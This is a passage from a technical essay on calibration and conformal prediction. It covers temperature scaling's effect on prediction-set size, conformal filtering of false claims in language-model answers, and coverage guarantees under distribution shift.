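however many held-out examples we have. For α = 0.1, this is 0.4. A forecast within ε of the true frequency would give an interval of width 2ε, so ε can't be below 0.2.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling don't avoid this problem because they never merge two different outputs. Binning avoids it by sorting the outputs into a fixed number of bins and replacing each output with the observed frequency in its bin, so many labels contribute to each forecast. With ten bins and 1,000 held-out cases in each, a bound from Gupta and colleagues guarantees that, with 90% probability, all ten forecasts are within about 0.07 of the true frequencies. With 10,000 cases in each bin, the margin falls to about 0.02.

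This impossibility result means that the success of temperature scaling depends on the network and the data, not that it usually fails. The result also concerns the exact frequency at each output, as the unbinned ECE does. The smooth calibration error pools nearby forecasts, so we can estimate it from data without this problem.

### Turning one guarantee into the other

Calibration of the whole probability vector implies coverage. If we add a calibrated model's answers to a set, from most to least likely, until their probabilities total at least 0.9, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues call this fact folklore. They point out that full calibration is often too much to require, and that a weaker form is enough, in which the total probability of the answers in the sets matches, on average, how often the sets contain the true answer.

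Calibrated confidence in the top answer does not ensure that a set of answers contains the right one as often as their total predicted probability implies. Suppose a network always gives its three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they are right 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its confidence in the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the set of the first two answers has a total predicted probability of 0.9 and a coverage of only 70%.

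Coverage of 90% doesn't determine how often the event happens among cases with the same forecast. To estimate that frequency, we have to merge cases into groups. Gupta and colleagues show that a short interval for the frequency in each group is then equivalent to approximate calibration, since the middle of the interval can serve as the forecast.

### What training still decides

The network and the score determine how large the sets are. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a score that is random noise. With 1,000 classes and 90% coverage, each class then has about a 90% chance of being in the set. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are useless because they contain about 900 classes on average. A network that is right 95% of the time and gives high probabilities mainly to correct answers could achieve the same coverage with about one class per set.

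Calibrating the network first therefore seems natural, and many researchers did so with temperature scaling. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested whether this helps. They compared the simple score described above with adaptive prediction sets (APS). The APS score of an answer is the total probability of all answers from the most likely one down to that answer. For probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the scores are 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00.

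These are their results at 90% coverage. The last column covers the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from 90%, and gives the average difference in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | Temperature | Set size, simple score | Set size, APS | Worst classes, APS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
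| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Temperature scaling hardly changed the sets from the simple score, but it made the APS sets larger. The overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% throughout, as the theory requires. (The average size of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 is possible because some sets were empty.)

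Dividing all the logits by the same number can make APS sets larger. Suppose that the threshold comes from a hard image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, where the second answer is right. The threshold is then 0.80, and a more typical image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set with one answer. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the threshold to 0.67, but it lowers the typical image's top probability further, to 0.64, so its set grows to two answers.

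Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same pattern with six methods, including label smoothing and mixup. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the methods lowered the ECE from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, but the average APS set grew from 4.9 classes to between 6.7 and 12.5. They found no clear effect with the simple score. Lowering the temperature made APS sets smaller. For one network on ImageNet, lowering it from 1.3 to 0.5 reduced the average set from 20 classes to 5. They therefore propose choosing the temperature to make the sets small instead of minimizing cross-entropy.

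The larger APS sets also covered the worst classes better, and APS exists mainly to improve coverage on hard cases, so I don't think these results show that calibration is bad for conformal prediction. Dabah and Tirer recommend using one temperature for the probabilities shown to users and another for the sets, with the second chosen according to how much the user values small sets relative to even coverage.

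*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that the effect of temperature scaling on set size depended on whether the fitted temperature sharpened or softened the probabilities. We expect temperature scaling to make APS sets smaller for recent underconfident image models, which need a temperature below 1. Other calibration methods may do better than temperature scaling. *JUCAL* (2026) reports that its method, which adjusts separately for noise in the data and for the model's lack of knowledge, gave sets that were overall no larger than its competitors'.

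Engineers can also train the network to produce small prediction sets. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) and *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) both build on methods that add a penalty for large sets to the classification loss. This penalty can move the optimum away from the true probabilities, so calibration may get worse, but the coverage guarantee still holds if the threshold comes from new held-out examples.

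### Sets of answers from language models

Conformal prediction applies directly to multiple-choice questions, because the model gives each letter a probability. The prediction set might be {A, C}. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the uncertainty estimates from conformal prediction were closely related to accuracy, so they could help filter out unreliable answers. They also examined what happens when the held-out questions come from a different subject than the new ones. The proof doesn't cover this realistic case, because history questions and chemistry questions aren't exchangeable.

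For an open-ended question, we can't score every possible answer, and a long list of paragraphs would be hard to use. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) keep a single answer and remove its least certain claims. An answer implicitly describes the set of possible facts that would make it correct, and removing claims enlarges that set. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true for any birthplace in Kentucky, and an empty answer is compatible with every possible truth.

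Suppose an answer makes four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the third is false. Removing every claim with a score of 0.5 or below leaves no errors, though it also removes the fourth, which is true. Mohri and Hashimoto find the lowest safe cutoff for each held-out answer, sort these cutoffs, and pick one by the usual rule. By the same ranking argument, at least 80% of new answers will contain no false claim if α = 0.2.

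They tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and checked the claims by hand. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers and counted how many of them repeated it. The table gives approximate results:

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | three-quarters |
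| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | 90% |

When they split the questions in half 1,000 times, using one half to choose the cutoff and the other to test it, the average share of fully correct answers was very close to the target. The share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which isn't surprising with 25 questions in each half.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, point out two weaknesses. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, and the filtered answers were correct substantially less often for subjects that were probably rare in the model's training text. The method can also remove too many claims. On a collection of medical questions, filtering with a 90% target kept an average of only 24% of the claims. They raised this to 39% by learning a better score from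 a combination of four existing ones.

Their other solution is to let the promised probability vary. For each answer, they choose a probability that should let them keep at least 70% of the claims, and they tell the user what it is. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%, and the method kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers.

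These stated probabilities are calibrated. Among answers with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claim, and this also holds within groups chosen in advance, such as medical topics. To achieve this, Cherian and colleagues replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question. Users can then see which answers to trust more, which they can't do when every answer has the same stated probability of 90%. Like ordinary coverage, the conformal guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets.

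Removing claims one by one works less well for reasoning, where a later step may make no sense without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to account for this dependence, and *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies conformal methods to the beginning of a model's reasoning.

### When the data change

If new cases differ from the held-out ones, the new score may no longer be equally likely to have each rank. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits the damage by giving each held-out example a weight. The coverage is then at least

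1 − α − Σ (weight of example i) × (distance for example i)

where the distance is the total variation distance, which measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if we swapped example i with the new case. It is zero for exchangeable data.

For example, suppose conditions drift slowly, so that the distance is 0.001 for the latest example, 0.002 for the one before it, and so on. With 99 equally weighted examples, coverage could fall by up to 5 points, from 90% to 85%. With only the latest 20, it could fall by up to 1 point, but the threshold would be less stable because it depends on fewer examples.

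If only the mix of cases changes, we can give more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new cases. Gupta and colleagues prove that this weighting preserves the calibration guarantee for binning if we know how much more common each description has become and this ratio stays within fixed limits. In practice we have to estimate the ratio, which requires assumptions about the data. Researchers are now adapting conformal methods to such changes in language models. For example, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Lin and others (2026) for shifts between domains.

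Another approach works when we learn the true answer soon after each prediction. With scores between 0 and 1, we can raise the threshold by 0.045 after every miss and lower it by 0.005 after every success. These changes cancel when one prediction in ten is a miss. The threshold can't move far outside this range, because the set contains every answer when the threshold is above 1 and none when it is below 0. After 1,000 predictions, the error rate must be within about 2 percentage points of 10%, however the data change. This guarantee covers only the average over time, so misses may still cluster just after a sudden change.
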